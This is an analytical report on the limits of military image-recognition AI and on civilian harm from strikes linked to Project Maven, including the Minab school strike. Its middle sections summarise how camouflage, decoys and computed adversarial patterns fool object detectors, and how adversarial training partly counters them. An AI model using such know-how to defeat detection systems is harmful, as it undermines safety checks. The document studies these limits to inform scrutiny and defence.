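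A detector can be inaccurate even when its confidence scores are correct. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores in fog, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. In another of the paper's experiments, a detector applied to unfamiliar images erred mostly by missing objects. A detector gives no score to a tank it misses, so nothing on the operator's screen gives a reason for doubt.

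A model's low confidence score is not a reliable warning of unfamiliar conditions. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a vision model that predicts whether a situation is safe, disturbing its input with darkness, blur and other changes. The chance that the model ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one fell from 94% to between 68% and 77%. But given one disturbed and one familiar input, measures based on the model's confidence identified the disturbed one at most 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate check for unusual input did much better.

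### Snow, new angles and missing turrets

Detectors can fail without any deception by the enemy. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first worked with a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence was 90%.

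Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the poor result. The report also omits the number of images and does not separate missed missiles from false alarms. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

The best-known recognition figures for a system in military use come from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for drone video and later became part of US targeting. Bloomberg published the figures in 2024. According to York's summary of them in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT* (2024), soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Military Times applies the same figures to objects in general and puts Maven below 30%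 in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither account gives the soldiers' score in snow, so the gap between people and software there is unknown. The tank figures measure recall, so they don't show how often Maven mistook something else for a tank.

That distinction may explain why two accounts of Maven's early performance differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy within a week of its combat trials. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, says that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. A detector that finds 80 of 100 real objects and raises 100 false alarms would fit both accounts. The accounts may also concern different places and tests.

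Some of the obstacles were mundane. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early algorithms judged each frame of video separately, so their detections flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. In later work on finding ships, spray on a boat's camera lens could interrupt tracking. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, the algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Such wrecks are common on a battlefield, but developers will mostly find pictures of intact tanks, and they might need 10,000 labelled images to train one algorithm.

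The 2024 figures are too old to describe Maven today. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the system can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". According to Defense One (2025), the agency's director said that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80%. That figure measures speed, so it doesn't show whether detections have become more accurate.

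A European test gives a more recent public measurement, though of different software. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on footage that defence companies and research institutes filmed in France and Norway. The footage shows people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles, some of them in snow or rain or partly behind trees. Only project members had access to it, so none of the detectors could have trained on it. The task was easy in one respect, because the detectors only had to label each object as a person or a vehicle.

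The best detector had an average precision of 29.3 out of 100. This score is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms, and a detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one enough. The best score on aerial images was 27.1. When more overlap was required, no detector scored above 10 on small objects in aerial images. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial images, but lowered it from 26.9 to 18.9 on ground images.

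These detectors were trained without military images, so the results show the limits of relying on civilian data, not the best an army could do. Some low scores also exaggerate the problem, because a detector could lose credit for a tank it had found if its box left out the gun barrel. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the test can't separate the effect of camera angle from that of place or weather.

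### Nets, branches and decoys

Camouflage removes or covers the features a detector relies on, whereas a decoy supplies them without the real object.

At the Dutch research institute TNO, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how camouflage affects a recent detector in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained it on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. On seven of those types, it scored 86.6 when the vehicles were uncovered and 56.8 when they were camouflaged (54.1 under branches and 60.4 under nets). Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, with the vehicle still clearly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The experiment doesn't show how often it would miss a tank under a net from several kilometres away.

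Ihor Matviyuk, who directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. He said it works well in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. His figure is one manufacturer's estimate, and the article gives no counts to support it, but he had little commercial reason to understate what such drones can do.

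Both sides in Ukraine also use decoys. Ukrainian workshops have built wooden and inflatable copies of Western rocket launchers and guns. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft on its airfields and laid car tyres across the wings of real bombers. Outside observers have suggested that the tyres might confuse missiles that compare the target with a stored image, though they might also have been meant to protect against small drones. Satellite photographs show the tyres, but not whether they ever saved an aircraft.

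Russia launched a combined total of 47 attack and decoy drones in one overnight attack, according to a Ukrainian Air Force report in a news item beside York's article. A decoy drone can work without a warhead because defenders who can't tell it from an armed one have to use ammunition on both.

Good decoys can greatly reduce a detector's precision in the field without changing its test results. If an army hides 10 real launchers among 30 copies, and the detector flags both at the same rate, three-quarters of its flags are wrong. Training it on more photographs of real launchers may not help, because the decoys copy the features in those photographs. The detector needs labelled examples of decoys, or evidence other than shape, such as engine heat or fresh vehicle tracks. As in Kosovo, video of the strike may not show that the target was a decoy.

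### Patterns computed to mislead a detector

Camouflage nets and wooden decoys can fool both people and software. A computed pattern on a vehicle can lower a detector's score even when a person can still see the vehicle clearly.

This is possible because the score depends a little on each of many thousands of pixels. Changes too small to matter alone can add up if they all push the score in the same direction, and anyone with a copy of the detector can use a computer to find them. The changes may be invisible to a person in a digital file, but a pattern used outdoors has to work despite printing, shadows, distance and changes of angle, so published examples tend to be large and conspicuous.

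In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a car detector on overhead images and tested whether printed patterns could hide real cars from it. They placed the patterns on car roofs or on the ground around a car, then photographed the cars from a drone above a car park and from a tall building beside a street. Without a pattern, the detector's score for the presence of an object was above 0.9 for the cars they show. The score fell to 0.315 and 0.396 for two cars with patterns on their roofs, and from 0.914 to 0.288 for a car with a pattern around it. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have missed all three.

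These are individual examples, not averages, and the detector was not especially good even before the attack. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, which is the worst case for the defender. They note that patterns made for one kind of detector often work poorly against another. An army that keeps its detector secret therefore has some protection, but less if it builds on a public model or if the enemy recovers a copy from a crashed drone.

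In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the experiment in South Korea and found that computer simulation was a poor guide to which pattern would work best outdoors. In simulation, the best pattern was one placed around the car, which cut the detector's score by 85.5% on average. Outdoors, a pattern on the roof worked best, cutting the score by roughly 66–80%. A defender who had tested the detector only in simulation would have prepared for the wrong pattern. Both teams attacked YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, so their numbers don't carry over to the systems that armies use now.

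### Why a fixed test can't limit an opponent's success

A test score is an average over the images that the testers chose. If e(a) is the share of vehicles that a detector misses when they have appearance a, and q(a) is the share of test images with that appearance, then

miss rate on the test = Σ q(a) e(a)

Testers choose the mix of vehicle appearances used to measure a recognition system's error rate, but in a war the enemy can give all its vehicles the appearance that the system gets wrong most often.

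A detector might miss 5% of tanks in general but 90% of those under one unusual covering. If that covering appears in 1% of the test images, the overall miss rate is about 6%, and a test with 10,000 images would measure it to within half a percentage point. If the enemy then puts the covering on every tank, the miss rate rises to 90%, even though the test result was correct for the images tested. The enemy would have to discover the covering first, but it may learn a good deal from which of its vehicles survive.

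Published research on patterns painted on vehicles shows how misleading a test against a single opponent can be. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tests several such patterns against the same detector and averages the scores across different kinds of weather. The detector scored 89.6 on ordinary vehicles and 86.5 against a pattern published in 2021. A tester who stopped there could have reported that the detector was robust. Against patterns from 2022 and 2023 it scored 63.5 and 40.2, and against the paper's own new pattern it scored 2.9. The new pattern's designers measured that last figure themselves, so it may overstate the pattern's effect, but each of the earlier results had also failed to predict the next.

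The US military's usual scale for judging whether equipment is ready does little to catch this. It runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operations. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI system could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose extensive tests under changing conditions, including teams who try to make the system fail. They also concede that complete confidence is impossible, since a more inventive enemy may find weaknesses that the test team missed.

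### Training on the enemy's methods

Edward Raff, a computer scientist at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, told Osborn in *AI's New Frontier* that the most effective defence so far was to attack the company's own models and add those attacks to the training data.

Stein and colleagues did something similar with ordinary camouflage. Because photographs of camouflaged vehicles are scarce, they used an image generator to add branches, nets and other coverings to the vehicles in their training photographs. When these edited images made up a quarter of the training data, the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, and its score on uncovered vehicles did not fall. Even placing black bars across the training photographs raised the camouflage score to 62.6, apparently because it taught the detector to recognize a vehicle when only part of it is visible.

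The method recovered less than half of the loss, and it worked best on coverings that the image generator could depict convincingly. The generator drew branches and nets well, but not multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. On vehicles with this camouflage, the detector's score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, a drop small enough to be chance. The researchers then adjusted the generator using 14 examples and doubled the share of edited images, and the score rose to 79.8. But the detector's overall score on camouflaged vehicles was 64.9, five points lower than with the original method. The developers had to know which covering to expect and have some pictures of it, so an enemy with a new covering would have an advantage until the developers caught up.

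### More sensors, the cost of deception and human eyes

The experiments so far used ordinary images. A wooden launcher that looks right in a photograph may be too cold in an infrared image and reflect radar differently from metal. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a design that combines several kinds of imaging to find camouflaged vehicles. Several sensors should be harder to fool than one, but how much they help depends on how the army combines them.

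Suppose that a decoy passes as real to a camera 80% of the time, to an infrared sensor 50% of the time and to a radar 30% of the time. Each sensor also has a 70% chance of detecting a real tank under camouflage. If the sensors make independent mistakes, three simple rules give these results:

| An object counts as a tank if | Decoys accepted | Camouflaged tanks found |
|---|---|---|
| all three sensors agree | 12% | 34% |
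| at least two agree | 55% | 78% |
| any one detects it | 93% | 97% |

A strict rule rejects most decoys but misses most camouflaged tanks, and a lenient one does the reverse. An enemy who uses both decoys and camouflage can exploit either rule. A program that weighs the strength of each signal could do better, but reducing one kind of error would still increase the other. The assumption that the sensors' errors are independent may also fail, because a decoy with a heater and metal reflectors is built to fool all three sensors at once.

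Such a decoy costs more, which limits deception. Camouflage also slows crews, who need time to put it on and may have to take it off before they move or fire. Matviyuk's exception for large offensives fits this, because an army on the move can't stay under its nets. A detector that forces the enemy to hide may therefore be worth having even if it finds few targets. Decoys, though, often cost the deceiver less than they cost the enemy. If a copy costs $20,000 and the missile it attracts costs $1 million, the builder spends less than the enemy even if only one copy in 20 draws a missile.

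*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the US technology policy group SCSP, argues that computer vision is mature and that critics should worry instead about its slow adoption by intelligence and defence organisations. Its case rests on two uses, spotting changes at places with a known baseline and following objects over time. Both are easier than identifying an unfamiliar object in a single picture. Repeated images of the same site can reveal signs of a decoy, such as a launcher that never moves or a hangar that nobody visits. SCSP could therefore be right about these uses even though detectors do badly in new locations, but its conclusion doesn't extend to an opponent who moves the decoys every night.

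People also make these mistakes. In the 2024 figures, soldiers failed to identify a tank correctly 16% of the time, and aircrews over Laos reported dummy trucks as real. People also tire and can look at only so many images. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy, says that algorithms can examine more than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. Algorithms also sometimes detect what people miss. According to Kraus, during an American raid in Somalia, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But a person is unlikely to overlook a car because of a printed sheet on its roof.

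## Project Maven, from Somalia to the school in Minab

The US military has used Project Maven's image recognition in war since 2017, and the programme has grown into its main software for planning strikes. In Syria in 2019, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but according to the only survivor, the men inside were farm workers on their way home. In Iran in 2026, missiles hit a primary school that a US database still listed as a military facility.

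### Image detection and the platform around it

Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner for Maven, but it withdrew in 2018 after protests over its involvement in AI targeting. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) traces this history for Airwars, a London-based group that records civilian harm, and draws partly on Katrina Manson's book about the programme.

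Several contractors trained the image-recognition algorithms on pictures and video from drones and other sensors. In December 2017, the military began running the algorithms on footage from war zones to pick out people and vehicles, starting in Iraq and Syria and at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. The first models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. Developers who expect early mistakes may prefer a place that attracts little attention, but fewer people there will notice and record the mistakes.

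Palantir contributed the Maven Smart System, a platform that merges intelligence and helps staff turn it into strikes. It takes in more than 150 kinds of data, according to *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, NDTV's report on a Bloomberg investigation. The platform can suggest targets and compare ways of attacking them, including the fuel and munitions required. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

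Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports two claims about Maven's output by Vice Admiral Whitworth, a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. He said that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000 people who handled targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. That is an average of one decision every 3.6 seconds. Neither claim includes the share of decisions that were correct.

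Staff can load targets onto the platform from an existing database as well as from image recognition. The software can then rank a database entry and match it with a weapon. These steps make the entry easier to act on but no more likely to be correct.

Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, does within the platform. Albergotti describes it as a tool that quickly scans and summarises documents, and says that language models are far from making targeting decisions. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Both accounts could be right if Claude sorted and summarised targets that people had already listed, since a ranked summary is also a kind of suggestion. None of the published accounts establishes whether Claude processed the record of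 the school.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound while a vehicle headed south through the village about 300 metres away. According to Shabibi, Maven detected the vehicle after human observers had missed it, and the ground commander called in an attack.

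The survivor, a 35-year-old father of five named Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had finished a day's work at an olive press. They were driving him home when helicopters attacked. He lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, it opened a second review but never released the results.

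This detection would count as a success in a test of image recognition, because there was a vehicle where the software found one. The attack also depended on the status claim that the people inside were a threat. The published accounts give no indication that the software made this claim, and they don't include what else the commander knew.

The detection still mattered, because otherwise the vehicle might have driven on unnoticed. Software that misses fewer vehicles gives a commander more of them to judge, perhaps in seconds and in the middle of a raid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 vehicles pass near a series of raids and only one carries fighters. Observers notice half of them, and commanders mistakenly attack one in ten of the harmless vehicles they know about. If software finds all 20, the expected number of mistaken attacks doubles from about one to about two. The chance of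 noticing the fighters also doubles, from 50% to 100%, so the soldiers have good reason to want the software. But to avoid the extra mistakes, commanders would need a better way to tell who is in a vehicle.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so the two years before December 2017 can be compared with the two years after. The figures come from Shabibi's article, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). Dividing deaths by strikes gives the deaths per strike.

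| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase corresponds to the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the extra strikes, and about 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

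The higher rate of harm could be due to chance. If nine of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

The rules for strikes also changed. President Donald Trump loosened them for parts of Somalia in March 2017, according to The Intercept (2020), and commanders there no longer had to be nearly certain that a strike would harm no civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and relied more on private contractors. Looser rules could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any new software. They also make it harder to compare the periods before and after Maven, because they were already in force for about nine months of the earlier period.

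Strikes were increasing before Maven arrived. The War Horse, a news site that covers the US military, gives 19 for 2016, the highest annual number of the Obama years. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists 35 air strikes for 2017, nearly all before Maven or in the month it arrived, and the Bureau lists 45 for 2018. The counts use different criteria, so they show only a rough trend, but the larger increase was from 2016 to 2017. The Bureau's figures for civilians killed by air strikes, 0–15 in 2017 and 2–11 in 2018, show no clear rise in Maven's first year.

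The death counts are uncertain too. An analysis in Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, describes how hard it is to establish who carried out a strike. Researchers who include every suspected US strike may blame the United States for attacks by other states, but if they are strict, they may miss covert American strikes that officials attributed to somebody else. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91–167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign, counting only deaths that US forces have confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. The US military has confirmed five. The minimum figures in the table add up to 104 for just four years, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so they probably include less certain reports or later revisions.

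Even perfect counts would not show whether strikes with Maven killed more or fewer civilians than those without it, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The total of 79 deaths in the later strikes is consistent with either result. If Maven supported only a tenth of those strikes, and the others killed 0.39 civilians each, as before, the strikes with Maven would have killed about 1.65 each, more than four times as many. If Maven supported half of them, and looser rules had raised the rate for the other half to 0.6, the strikes with Maven would have killed 0.43 each, fewer than the strikes without it.

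Bot Mutiny reports Shabibi's warning that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. His article nevertheless claims that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the Somali figures provide none. A Palantir spokesperson told him that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the figures can't confirm that.

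### No record of which strikes used AI

A strike in Iraq shows how poor the records can be. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

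When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said CENTCOM had no way of knowing whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. If CENTCOM can't tell which strikes used the software, the lack of any indication is weak evidence that this one did not. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that investigated the technology used in choosing the target.

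Better records are feasible. Whitworth said his agency had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products, and an army could add a similar label to its strike records. But Hudson writes in an opinion piece for Foreign Policy in Focus that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If so, labels alone would not be enough for a comparison, because there would be few strikes without Maven. The military could still record which of the software's functions staff used, such as detecting a vehicle, summarising a file or suggesting the target, and at which step they used them.

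### How a school stayed on the target list

Minab is a city of about 76,000 people in southern Iran, near the Strait of Hormuz. Its Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), one of Iran's armed forces. The school took in Guard officers' children and other local children. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that the site was fenced off and converted more than a decade before the attack. NDTV reports that the school had existed for almost a decade, and that satellite images show the separating walls and entrances finished by 2017. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

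The American classification did not change. In 2019 an analyst noticed the new construction and recorded it, but in a system not linked to the main database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says analysts later reviewed the building several times without anyone updating that database.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Outdated target data was a problem before the war with Iran. Some of the data the military used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The military also keeps no-strike lists of protected places, but Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told Associated Press that it was well known there that these lists were out of date. The centre had been updating them until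 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff.

According to NDTV, the New York Times reported that the officials choosing targets had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls, and probably the playground, because both appeared in images from 2018. Either the officials' images were older than reported, or their resolution was too poor, or someone saw the new features but did not understand what they meant. A misreading would require a better reviewer rather than a newer or sharper image.

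In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered a massive air attack on Iran at short notice. Planners had to find targets whose destruction would paralyse the Iranian military before it could respond, and the Guard's naval sites near the strait ranked high. Staff entered the school into Maven as an IRGC facility, along with other possible targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

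The site was a deliberate target, meaning that planners had chosen it in advance. Albergotti's sources said that lawyers scrutinise the list of such targets and that reviewers normally check them again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Intelligence agencies could also have vetted the target, an optional step in US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

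By then, Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. According to the officials Bloomberg interviewed, no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. They said such a review was not mandatory but could have reduced the risk.

The attack came on Saturday 28 February, a school day. After news that bombs were falling on Tehran, staff called parents to collect their children. One father drove his ten-year-old son away and heard the explosions ten minutes later. NDTV reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school's compound, but Associated Press could not verify how many weapons hit the school itself. Associated Press also found damage to at least five buildings on the base.

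Reports of the death toll differ. Iranian state media soon gave a toll of 168, according to the Associated Press, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites state media for at least 175. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the final toll from Minab's prosecutor.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
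|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 168, or at least 175 | "many" |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 157 identified by name, up to 168 in all | 123 |
| Bloomberg, as relayed by NDTV | more than 150 | at least 123 |

The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils killed, so some early descriptions of the dead as mainly schoolgirls appear to be wrong. His total also includes the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. The lists largely agree despite the Iranian government's control over information, and Airwars spent months checking identities against public sources.

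### An old entry on a new screen

The entry listing the site as an IRGC facility had once been correct, but it became outdated when the site changed. This error could arise without an algorithm misreading an image or giving a bad score.

Suppose that every entry in a database was correct when an analyst made it, and that each site has the same chance h of changing its use in any year. If nobody updates the entries and no site changes back, the share still correct after t years is

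(1 − h)ᵗ

If one site in 200 changes each year, about 34 of every 1,000 target entries will be wrong after seven years, and about 95 after 20 years. This rate is hypothetical, and many of the changed sites would be empty or still military in some other way, but even a small yearly rate of change matters a great deal to an army that attacks 1,000 places in a day.

A platform that merges many sources can make this harder to notice. On a planner's map, a site last checked in 2016 can look the same as one that a drone filmed yesterday, unless the software shows the date of the evidence for each label. The date of the last edit is not enough, because a clerk might correct a spelling in 2025 without looking at the building. Several feeds may also repeat the same old entry, and a planner could mistake the repetition for confirmation. The published accounts don't describe what Maven showed about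 the age of the Minab record.

Even accurate new information can be misread. A teachers' union representative told Associated Press that the school was one of more than 30 of the same name set up for families close to the Guard or other state institutions. A search that linked the building to the Guard might have seemed to confirm the old label, though the link was that officers sent their children there. Zaidan's contacts with al-Qaeda also had an innocent explanation.

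### Who or what was to blame

Albergotti's article, published less than three weeks after the attack, blamed people. Former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told him that analysts had built the target list over decades, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They also said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list.

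*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab in a series of American errors. A US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in October 2015, two years before the military first used Maven, so armed forces can evidently attack the wrong people without AI. In August 2021, another US strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a mistaken identification.

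Later accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry give AI a larger role. According to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that some people at CENTCOM had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though nobody has explained where that expectation came from.

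A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to believe such tools do more than the contract requires.

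Palantir may be right that the software worked as specified, and investigators may also be right that people trusted it to do more. A planner who thinks the platform has checked for stale records has less reason to check them himself. If the platform has not, nobody checks them, even though the software worked as specified and the planner did what he understood to be his job. What Palantir told its users about the software's limits therefore matters as much as the contract does.

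The case against reliance on AI still has a gap. The officials described what some CENTCOM staff expected, but they did not identify anyone who approved the Minab target because he thought Maven had checked it. The same people might have died if every planner had distrusted the platform but worked from the same old entry under the same deadline. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

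Final authority is not much of a safeguard if everyone who reviews the target reads the same wrong record. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

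The United States also chose to rush. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets planned in advance differs from responding to an attack with no time to plan. Fast targeting software is usually defended on the grounds that the enemy will not wait, but that defence is weaker here because the school had been there for years and the United States chose when to start the war.

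The software probably contributed most by speeding up targeting. In a slow process, an outdated entry may go months without leading to a strike, and someone may correct it in the meantime. A platform that reduces hours of work to minutes lets the same number of people put many more entries into an opening attack. As with the Gospel in Gaza, more strikes can then mean more wrong ones even if the error rate does not rise. Albergotti concedes a version of this point when he writes that automation could make deadly errors at scale.

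He mainly compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, although each crash gets more attention. The comparison would support military AI if anyone had the equivalent figures. Car companies can divide crashes by miles driven, but CENTCOM says it can't tell whether a particular strike used AI, and no one has published rates of wrong targets with and without Maven.

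The state's duty under the law of war is the same whichever account is correct. A UN investigation found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the site was a military target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

### Would more AI have caught the mistake?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. A closer look at satellite images or an ordinary internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. The argument is plausible because computer vision is good at comparing two pictures of the same place, and the school was not hidden.

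The military already had software that compares satellite images for changes. According to Albergotti, reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have passed the target on for this kind of analysis. The reviewers had old information and little reason to suspect anything, so they may never have requested it. The software could have helped only if the military had run it on every target, with recent images.

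Some targeting experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times want an automatic check of targets against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing whatever it flags. This would be far more practical than SKYNET's search for couriers because the list of targets is short. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites. A check that finds four of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce about 54 flags. Only about 7% would be correct, but seven analysts could review them all in a day at an hour per flag. A false alarm would take up an hour of an analyst's time, whereas one in SKYNET's search could have led to someone's death.

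The check would work only for places that appear on the map. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school, so planners should review a flagged site again rather than remove it automatically. The fifth civilian site in the example would pass without a flag. If planners then treated it as cleared, it could receive less scrutiny than it would have without the check. What some CENTCOM staff reportedly believed about Maven carries the same danger.

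Simpler measures could also have worked. The 2019 note was correct, and a link between two databases would have brought it to the people developing targets. A rule against striking a fixed site until someone has looked at a recent image of it might have worked too. Neither measure requires AI, though software could enforce the rule.

Palantir has reportedly changed its software since the attack so that it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The change suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since the company says it had never been responsible for finding such problems. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published a test of how many outdated entries the new version finds.

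### The unpublished investigation

Most of what is known about the American side of the Minab strike comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, so the whole account is unlikely to be invented, but several may have repeated the same internal findings. They may also have had interests to protect. An official who opposed the staff cuts has reason to stress them, and one who helped introduce Maven has reason to blame the database. The satellite images are better evidence because outsiders can inspect them, but they show only what analysts could have seen.

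The Pentagon began its investigation in March 2026. An initial inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible, and officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel had known this within hours. Trump has publicly suggested that Iran was responsible, and in July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

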